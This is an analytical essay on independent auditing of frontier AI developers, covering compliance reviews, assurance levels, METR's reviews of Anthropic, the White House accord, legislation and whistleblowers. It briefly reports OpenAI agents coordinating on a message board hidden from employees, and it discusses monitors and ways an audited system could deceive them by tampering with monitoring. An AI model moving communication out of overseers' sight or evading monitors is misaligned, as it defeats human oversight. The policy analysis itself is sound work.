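To test a commitment this way, a reviewer needs to know which events it covers and what counts as a failure. A promise to use "appropriate safeguards" specifies neither. If two reviewers disagree about whether a safeguard was appropriate, running 299 trials won't settle the question. Homewood and colleagues quote a clause in Anthropic's framework under which the company "may also solicit external expert input" before final decisions. Anthropic would comply with this clause whether or not it consulted any experts. Homewood and colleagues suggest replacing such clauses with conditions that would trigger a consultation.

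Anthropic has written some commitments that are much easier to test. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* describes a goal of building, by January 1, 2027, an internal method of getting past its chemical and biological weapons filters that works at least as well as the combined efforts of outsiders paid for finding such weaknesses. The company compared an automated system with the results of its reward programs from April to September 2026, and declared the goal complete on October 6. An outsider could repeat that comparison. But the published verdict is Anthropic's own, and the comparison used only the biological weapons filters.

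### Continuous monitoring

Even 299 successful halts wouldn't show what happened between tests. Continuous monitoring can, because software checks the logs constantly and alerts someone to suspicious activity, but it has to cover the right systems. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that OpenAI had closely watched only its "highest risk workloads" before the attack on Hugging Face. For months, its agents had worked together by leaving notes on a message board that employees didn't know about. A reviewer might have found this weakness just by asking which workloads nobody was watching.

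OpenAI has since expanded its monitoring, and The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reports how much computing power this takes. That computing power would probably cost a leading developer far more than any auditor's fee. The monitors also examine a model's reasoning, which OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki has acknowledged does not always accurately reflect the model's motives. A reviewer should therefore compare the reasoning with what the agent did.

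Outsiders with lasting access to logs could become a security risk. Homewood and colleagues cite a study that found 247 security incidents caused by third parties at public companies between 2000 and 2020. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, reported two incidents. In March, attackers stole a key that let them use public AI models at METR's expense. In May, attackers probed its systems and tried but failed to reach internal data through a connection that METR had exposed by mistake. METR believes the attackers got no sensitive information, but called both incidents near misses.

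The objection justifies controlling access carefully, but not refusing it. Reviewers can work on the company's own computers, each with access only to the systems they need. In the halt test, they don't need the power to stop a job, since an employee can send the order while they watch. Reviewers may also find weaknesses that attackers would otherwise have used.

### Three designs for a compliance review

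Homewood and colleagues combine these kinds of evidence into three designs for a compliance review, in which an outsider checks whether a developer follows its own framework. They distinguish this from an adequacy review, which checks whether the framework and its safeguards are good enough. A compliance review can therefore find a policy-practice gap, but it isn't meant to find a means-ends gap.

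| | Minimalist | More ambitious | Comprehensive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer | One of the Big Four accounting firms | Big Four firm and an AI evaluation firm | Big Four firm and specialists in several fields |
| Evidence | Mainly organization charts, board minutes and public statements | Also internal procedures and staff interviews | Also observation of daily work, system logs and technical tests |
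| Standard | The framework as written | A short list of controls | A detailed list of controls |
| What the public learns | That a review took place | The overall result | A summary of the findings |
| If the developer fails | No duty to delay anything | It delays certain actions until it complies in a few key areas | It delays certain actions until it complies in a broader set of key areas |
| Timing | Whenever the developer chooses | Every 12 months | Every 12 months |

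The minimalist design is cheap and exposes few secrets, but I doubt it would reveal much. PwC, one of the Big Four accounting firms, examined Facebook's controls more thoroughly than this and still passed them. Homewood and colleagues rate the Big Four highly for reputation and experience with compliance reviews, but low for knowledge of AI. They also acknowledge that reading only high-level documents gives limited assurance about what staff do.

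The more ambitious design is an improvement because interviews and procedures can show how people work. It also makes the review harder to ignore if the developer has agreed in advance to delay a release until it fixes certain failures, though staff may rush a superficial repair to get the release back on schedule. Only the comprehensive design includes the logs and tests that would show whether a system like Control Room works, but it takes the most staff time, exposes the most sensitive information and costs the most.

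Homewood and colleagues expect reviews to improve compliance, partly because studies in other fields have found that employees do better work when they anticipate an audit. They also think evidence that one company is keeping its safeguards could make it easier for competitors to keep theirs. These arguments are sensible, but the researchers didn't measure how any of the three designs affects AI developers.

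A long list of controls can also turn the review into box-ticking. In one of the paper's examples, a developer wants its safety case to remain accurate after a model's release. Its controls include naming two employees to monitor the safety case, reviewing possible threats every quarter and holding a meeting after each release. The reviewer marks each control "yes" or "no." A developer could earn every "yes" while the safety case went out of date. To check for this, the reviewer could use a test copy to change a fact the safety case depends on and see whether the two employees notice.

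The better remedy is to add tests of results. Dropping the list wouldn't solve the problem, because a reviewer who applies a vague framework directly may be checking criteria that almost any conduct would meet.

### AI Assurance Levels

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to show how much confidence a favorable review deserves. At higher levels, auditors need more time and access, and they take less of what the company says on trust.

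| Level | Duration and rough cost | What an auditor could conclude | What the auditor could still miss | Readiness, as estimated in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; $300,000 to $600,000 | One system showed no glaring problems | Practice that differs from the documents; hidden systems | Already in use |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months; $1 million or more | Practice matched policy in the areas examined | Problems outside the sample; sustained deception | Early to mid-2026 |
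| AAL-3, high | Several years; several million dollars a year | The company had no major undisclosed training run | Sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring | Possibly early 2027 |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; several million dollars a year | The company kept to agreed limits, even if it was trying to cheat | Entirely new ways of evading the checks | Possibly late 2027 |

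At AAL-1, auditors test a model from outside, read selected documents and interview a few key people. They rely heavily on the company's own statements and can't detect most differences between documents and practice, so even a good AAL-1 audit does little to show whether a developer follows its own framework. Brundage and colleagues call AAL-1 the peak of current practice and recommend it as a minimum for frontier AI.

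AAL-2 is the first level designed to find a gap between policy and practice. Auditors repeat some of the company's tests, read decision records and interview staff in several departments. They also check that the model they examined is the one the company released. But they assume that the areas they sampled are typical and that nobody is actively deceiving them. The 59-trial halt test would provide evidence at this level, because a company determined to cheat might be able to hide jobs from the reviewer.

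Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. Cost should not be much of an obstacle, since $1 million is less than 0.2 percent of yearly revenue for any developer that counts as large under SB 53.

The top two levels were not yet feasible when the paper appeared, and the dates in the table assume that large investments began soon afterwards. The main difficulty is proving that something did not happen. To show that a company has no secret training run, auditors must account for its computing power, which requires trustworthy records of what each group of chips was doing. At AAL-4, they would also have to check the chips for tampering, make unannounced inspections and use several independent teams. Brundage and colleagues compare this to verifying an arms control treaty.

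They also insist that auditors examine the whole company, because a correct finding about one system can give a false impression of the rest. For example, a July 2026 audit of OpenAI's best-known public product would not have covered the internal test that led to the attack on Hugging Face.

A harder problem is that AI systems are changing faster than the methods for evaluating them, as Krywko reports in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors state the conditions under which each conclusion holds and withdraw it when those conditions change. Auditors would review slow-moving matters such as governance once or twice a year, examine major releases and incidents as they happen, and monitor fast-changing software automatically. This would keep audit reports from going out of date unnoticed, but auditors still couldn't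 test for a danger that nobody yet knows how to measure. Simple controls are easier to recheck. A reviewer can repeat the same halt test on OpenAI's software, even though the software may change every week.

### The Frontier Model Forum's view

The Frontier Model Forum supports third-party assessment but describes a more limited role for it. Outside assessors can confirm a developer's work by repeating its tests or reviewing its methods and reasoning. They can also test a model with their own methods, including attempts to get past its safeguards. Finally, they can supply skills or staff that the developer lacks.

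Supplying skills and staff is useful but doesn't check the developer. Repeating tests comes closer to a check. According to the Forum, it often reveals subtle errors, such as results that change with small differences in a question's wording. But it takes a lot of time and computing power, and assessors may have trouble getting a nearly identical model and complete instructions. Even a careful repeat won't match exactly, because models can give different answers to the same question.

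The Forum says that outside assessments complement rather than replace internal safety work. Under its report, which does not cover assessments of regulatory compliance, developers decide when to bring in assessors and how deeply they should look. Giving developers this control makes sense for improving a test, since internal teams know their systems best and few outsiders are qualified. But it is a poor way to find broken promises, because a developer can keep assessors away from whatever has gone wrong. At AAL-3, by contrast, auditors could examine any area that concerned them.

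The Forum's members would be subject to stricter audits, so they have an interest in limiting auditors' role. But their report openly describes the weakness of document review, and that weakness is one of the best arguments for giving outsiders more access.

### Outside reviews of Anthropic

According to Homewood and colleagues, Anthropic and G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi, had committed by May 2025 to commissioning outside compliance reviews. METR's reviews of Anthropic in fall 2026 focused on how dangerous its models were rather than on compliance, but they still show what reviewers can do with different kinds of access.

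*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was the lightest review. The three METR reviewers used only Anthropic's internal risk report. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review but did neither. The reviewers made minor changes in response to Anthropic's comments and say none of their conclusions changed.

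Anthropic said in *An update on independent evaluators*, published on October 15, 2026, that it had begun giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. It was also working with the nonprofit SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, and was in early talks with Hugging Face. *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* (春夏冬, 2026) reports that six METR staff received company hardware, a place to work and nearly the same access to internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic could not veto publication of their risk analysis.

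METR published its first results under this arrangement, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), three weeks after the announcement. The review drew on a private version of the report and extensive other internal data. METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's models as of July 15 was low, but thought the models might already have crossed the early warning threshold for automated AI research.

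This disagreement matters because crossing a threshold can trigger stricter safeguards. Developers can also change the thresholds. Anthropic's August report lists updates since its previous report to the thresholds for automated research and for biological and chemical weapons. A reviewer therefore has to establish which version applied when.

The companion report, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), shows how secrecy limits what the public gains from a well-informed reviewer. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the redactions protected confidential information that could speed up other developers, which is a legitimate concern, especially if faster competitors would take less care. But because of the redactions, readers have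 to trust METR's judgment on the points where the evidence would have helped them most.

METR's terms offer a partial solution because they let METR disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended on them. METR also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. The public version of Facebook's 2021 privacy assessment told readers much less. Brundage and colleagues propose going further by giving the full report to the audited company's board and, in some cases, to regulators.

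METR's access seems deep enough for AAL-2, but its work was quick and covered one kind of risk, whereas AAL-2 calls for months of work and a broader look at the company. METR also did not test whether staff followed Anthropic's framework day to day. Aswad (2026), in *Frontier AI and Independent Evaluations*, questions whether Anthropic's approach will create meaningful oversight.

One reason for doubt is that Anthropic can refuse outside testing. *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026) reported in September that the company had declined to submit its latest model to a leading British AI safety institute for testing. Five weeks later, Anthropic announced METR's new access.

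## Who appoints, pays and supervises AI auditors

On September 29, 2026, leaders of six AI companies signed a two-page agreement with President Trump, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is Trump's preferred term for AI). The companies are Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and SpaceX, which owns Elon Musk's xAI. Each agreed to have an independent outsider assess whether its safety controls work. Each company will hire its own assessor, as Facebook hired PwC.

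### The White House accord

Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists the four layers of checking that the companies accepted:

- **Internal controls** to monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, during training and after release. These cover cyber, biological and chemical risks, and should keep models from hacking or entering systems in unintended ways.
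- **An internal team** to check that the controls work and that somebody fixes the problems it finds.
- **An external auditor or evaluator**, independent of the company, to assess whether the controls work.
- **An independent committee of the board** to receive reports from the people who run the controls and from both sets of auditors, and to make sure the company fixes the problems.

The board committee is a good idea. Equifax's internal auditors described the patching problems in 2015, but nobody formally checked whether the company had fixed them. Directors responsible for making sure that audit findings were fixed would have had a reason to ask about the repairs.

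The accord had no deadlines, but the companies agreed to some on December 3, when they met Trump's AI task force, chaired by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists five deadlines.

| Deadline | What each company agreed to do |
|---|---|
| December 31, 2026 | Form the internal team |
| December 31, 2026 | Hire the external auditor |
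| December 31, 2026 | Announce a roadmap and timeline for technical safety controls |
| January 31, 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls in place |
| January 31, 2027 | "Aim" to have the board committee meet and review compliance |

The deadlines are in an odd order, because a company must hire its auditor a month before it has to finish the standards that the auditor would presumably apply. The company also writes those standards itself. PwC's opinions on Facebook had the same weakness, since they relied on management's own description of the controls. The board committee may also meet too early to learn much. Checking practice against policy in several parts of a company takes months, so in January the directors will probably hear mostly from the managers they oversee.

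The auditor's job has also become less clear. In September, the auditor was to assess whether the controls work. In December, the companies agreed to hire an auditor "to monitor model safety," according to the White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. A firm that monitors models is running a control, so someone else would have to check the firm. The wording may only be loose drafting, but a company could use it to get an easier audit.

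Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, points out that the accord does not define who is qualified to do the assessments, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Stan adds that there is no deadline for finishing an audit. The board committee will receive the results, but the companies have not promised to share them with the government or the public.

The accord carries no penalty either. Trump called it morally binding and told reporters that AI companies should police themselves. When his task force started work in October, it told developers to report incidents and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated," according to Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*. But the accord created no new regulatory requirements for the task force to enforce.

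A company could still get into legal trouble, with the FTC or under SB 53, by lying about its compliance. Announcing an independent audit and never holding one would therefore be a real risk. But if the company hired a friendly firm for two weeks, it could truthfully say that it had kept its word.

The accord lets a company release a model before its auditor has finished or even started work. But Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) had reported in July that the heads of three signatories, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, all wanted outsiders to scrutinize frontier models before the public could use them.

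### Checking provisions in law

California and New York don't require an outside audit. California's SB 53 requires large developers to describe how they use outside assessors, but they can comply by describing very little. New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect in January 2027, is similar but gives developers only 72 hours to report a safety incident and creates an oversight office in the state's financial regulator. Illinois has also adopted a framework inspired by SB 53, according to the Carnegie Endowment report by Ziosi and colleagues.

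Under the European Union's AI Act, by contrast, the European Commission can evaluate a powerful model itself or appoint independent experts to do it. It can do this to investigate serious risks, or when the developer's documents are not enough to judge compliance. Developers can show that they comply with the Act by following a voluntary code of practice, which adds outside evaluators whom they choose. Meta refused to sign the code in 2025.

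| | Who chooses the outsider | Who pays | Access | Who gets the results | After a bad result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House accord | The company | The company | Not defined | The board committee | The company should fix the problem; no penalty |
| SB 53 and the RAISE Act | The company, if it wants one | The company | Whatever the company allows | The public gets a summary of the outsider's role | No automatic consequence; the state can sue over violations, for up to $1 million each, or $3 million for repeat violations in New York |
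| EU AI Act | The Commission | The Commission | The model, and its source code if necessary | The Commission | The Commission can restrict or recall the model, and fine the developer up to 3 percent of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| EU code of practice | The company | The company | Enough to test the model properly | The EU's AI Office | The company must reduce unacceptable risks before going ahead; the Commission can step in |

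The Commission's evaluations are the only ones in which the developer doesn't choose the examiner. They also carry the heaviest penalties by far, since even the smallest developer faces a maximum fine of €15 million. But the Commission doesn't have to evaluate any particular model, so a developer could go years without an evaluation. The code's evaluators come more regularly, although a company may do without them if its model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or if it searched early and found nobody qualified. They mainly test models, so a developer could pass even if its staff ignored half of its framework.

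Ziosi and colleagues describe SB 53 as a "trust but verify" law, which trusts companies to design their own safeguards and empowers government bodies to verify their claims. So far there has been more trust than verification. California receives summaries and incident reports that the developers write, and when the attorney general wanted more from OpenAI, he had to issue subpoenas. Ziosi and colleagues think California will need to strengthen its "evaluation and assessment ecosystem," which implies that it has too few people who can do the checking.

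The US government has considered a stronger role in evaluating AI models. Under one proposal, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), an office in the Commerce Department, would have to evaluate each frontier model before release. CAISI could not block a release, and if it missed its deadline the developer could go ahead, so developers would benefit if CAISI were understaffed. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), from the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, concludes that the requirement would be only as effective as CAISI's capacity allowed.

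An auditor also needs something definite to check. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill drafted in July, treats risk mitigation as acceptable if it makes a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, considering the probability and size of both. To apply this test, an auditor might have to weigh faster drug research against a small chance of an engineered pandemic. Two honest auditors could reach opposite conclusions, and a company free to choose between them could hire the one more likely to rule in its favor. A rule like OpenAI's 35-second halt leaves auditors much less room to disagree.

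### Changing who pays and who chooses

The usual proposal for the payment problem is for developers to pay into a common fund, which then pays the auditors. The sums would be small. If each of the accord's six signatories had a $1 million audit every year, and a second team repeated a fifth of the work at the same rates, the program would cost $7.2 million a year, or $1.2 million per company.

If the developers run the fund together, they have a shared interest in lenient auditors, and the fund could end up serving that interest as a trade association would. If the government runs it, officials could send the harshest auditors to a company that had angered the president. An independent board with fixed terms would reduce both dangers, but politicians or companies would still appoint its members. A pooled fund also does little if each developer can still choose its auditor.

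Random assignment would stop developers from choosing their own auditors. In Gujarat, India, it was part of a package of changes to pollution audits that cut false reports of compliance by about 80 percent. But Gujarat had dozens of audit firms that knew how to measure smoke and wastewater, while very few firms understand both frontier AI and auditing. With such a small pool, developers could manipulate the draw.

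Suppose ten firms are qualified and three of them are lenient. A random draw gives a developer a 30 percent chance of a lenient auditor. If firms can't audit companies they have advised, the developer could hire five of the strict firms as consultants, leaving five eligible firms and raising that chance to 60 percent. The people running the draw could prevent this by barring audit firms from consulting for any developer, but some of the best evaluators might then choose consulting over auditing. Randomly assigned auditors would also need time to learn each developer's systems.

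The United States has had a similar debate about credit rating agencies, which bond issuers choose and pay to rate their bonds. After the 2008 financial crisis, Congress told the Securities and Exchange Commission to study a system in which a board would assign the agencies instead. The commission published its study in 2012 and did not adopt the system. Critics had warned that investors would treat an assigned rating as government-approved, and that agencies with guaranteed work would have less reason to do it well. The second warning also applies to assigned AI auditors, unless someone rechecks their work and pays them according to its accuracy.

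A more modest change would fit the accord as it stands. Since 2002, a committee of independent directors at each US public company, rather than its managers, has had to hire, pay and oversee the financial auditor. The signatories have already promised to have an independent committee, which could hire the AI auditor as well. A safety chief would then no longer choose who audits the safety department. The directors would still work for a company that loses money when an audit delays a release, and at Meta they serve under a chief executive who controls most of the shareholder votes. The change would therefore be a much smaller improvement than Gujarat's.

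### Accrediting and inspecting the auditors

Desai wants assessors to meet minimum qualifications, use transparent methods, disclose conflicts of interest and be subject to independent quality oversight. She also wants their reports to state their scope and limits, so that customers do not mistake a narrow review for a general endorsement. In her example, which the accord does not clearly rule out, a firm helps to design a developer's controls, agrees to a narrow scope for its review and then approves the controls.

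Desai runs Schellman, which sells accredited AI assurance, as her article discloses. If the signatories adopted her standards, firms like hers would face less competition from unaccredited ones. Her criticism of the accord is still correct, and readers can easily check it against the accord's four layers. Her four remedies deserve more suspicion, because they would all leave the developer choosing and paying its auditor, and assurance firms depend on that arrangement for their business.

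She also praises a joint offering by the accountants' body AICPA and the company AIUC, which combines a SOC 2 examination with technical tests of AI agents. The testers repeat their work every quarter, which is better than a yearly visit when the product changes every week. But the offering examines agents, so a good result would not show that a developer follows its own safety framework.

Accreditation has not reliably ensured good audits. PwC had every license it needed when it approved Facebook's controls. Its later, harsher report on Facebook suggests that it was able to do good work, but a license doesn't ensure that a firm will. Accreditation can also select the wrong people. Requirements written around large accounting firms might exclude a small nonprofit like METR, which knows far more than they do about AI models. If the requirements focused on technical skill instead, they might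 admit people who have never tested a control. Desai herself says that neither background qualifies someone to assess everything. The American Enterprise Institute argues that the technology changes too fast for prescriptive rules, and the same argument applies to licensing exams.

California will have an early version of accreditation in its state registry of AI auditors. The registry is due by January 1, 2029, two years after the accord's deadline for hiring auditors.

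Another safeguard is to inspect the auditors' work. Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board to do this in finance after the energy company Enron, whose auditor had approved its accounts, collapsed in 2001. The board's inspectors reopen a selection of audits and look for missing evidence. They found that auditors had not gathered enough evidence to support their opinion in 46 percent of the audits reviewed in 2023 and 39 percent in 2024. Hardly anyone would have known this without the inspections. The inspectors concentrate on risky audits, so the average audit is probably better. Still, these failures occurred at licensed firms that had known for two decades that their work might be inspected.

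The main argument against an equivalent for AI is that six signatories would produce perhaps six full audits a year, too few to justify a large agency or to reveal much about any one audit firm's error rate. The agency would also need people with the same rare skills as the auditors, and each additional person with access to a developer's secrets makes a leak more likely. CAISI could do a smaller version of the job by repeating a random sample of each auditor's tests. This would require access to the systems the auditor tested, which the accord does not give it, but CAISI would not need to examine every model before a deadline or have the power to block a release.

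### Employees who report violations

Employees can sometimes tell regulators about problems that no auditor thought to ask about, as MORSECORP's head of security did. SB 53 prohibits retaliation against employees who report that a developer has broken the law or created a specific and substantial danger through catastrophic risk. The employee needs reasonable cause to believe this but doesn't have to be right. If she sues and shows that her report contributed to her dismissal, the company loses unless it has clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it.

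SB 53's whistleblower protection covers only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer on a product team who notices that a monitor has been off for a month would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which protects reports of illegal conduct. SB 53 doesn't protect contractors, although they may be the first to notice a problem like Anthropic's missing filters, which affected exchanges with contractors. An outside auditor's staff are not the developer's employees either, so a junior auditor whose boss softened a finding would need to find protection elsewhere.

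SB 53 fixed one problem with whistleblower protection. In June 2024, current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind argued in an open letter that ordinary whistleblower laws gave them little protection, because those laws cover reports of illegal activity and many of the risks that worried them were not regulated. Under SB 53, a large developer breaks California law if it departs from its own framework, so an employee who reports the departure is reporting something illegal. This works best when the framework is clear. After OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, an employee who thought the model needed more safeguards would have had to risk her career on her reading of a sentence that the company called ambiguous.

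EU law offers whistleblowers broader protection. The EU's whistleblower directive covers reports of AI Act violations, protects contractors as well as employees, and lets people go directly to the authorities. But most people who work on frontier models at American companies are in the United States, where the directive is little help to them.

Employees also have financial reasons to stay quiet. Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to sign agreements not to criticize it, and those who refused risked losing equity they had already earned. The company dropped the terms after the news site Vox reported on them. Employees who own shares still stand to lose money if their report delays a product or leads to a lawsuit, and SB 53 offers them no reward to offset the loss.

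Adding a reward for whistleblowers would not help much at current penalties. MORSECORP's security chief received 18.5 percent of the settlement. The same share of SB 53's maximum penalty for one violation would be $185,000, less than a year's pay for many researchers at these companies.
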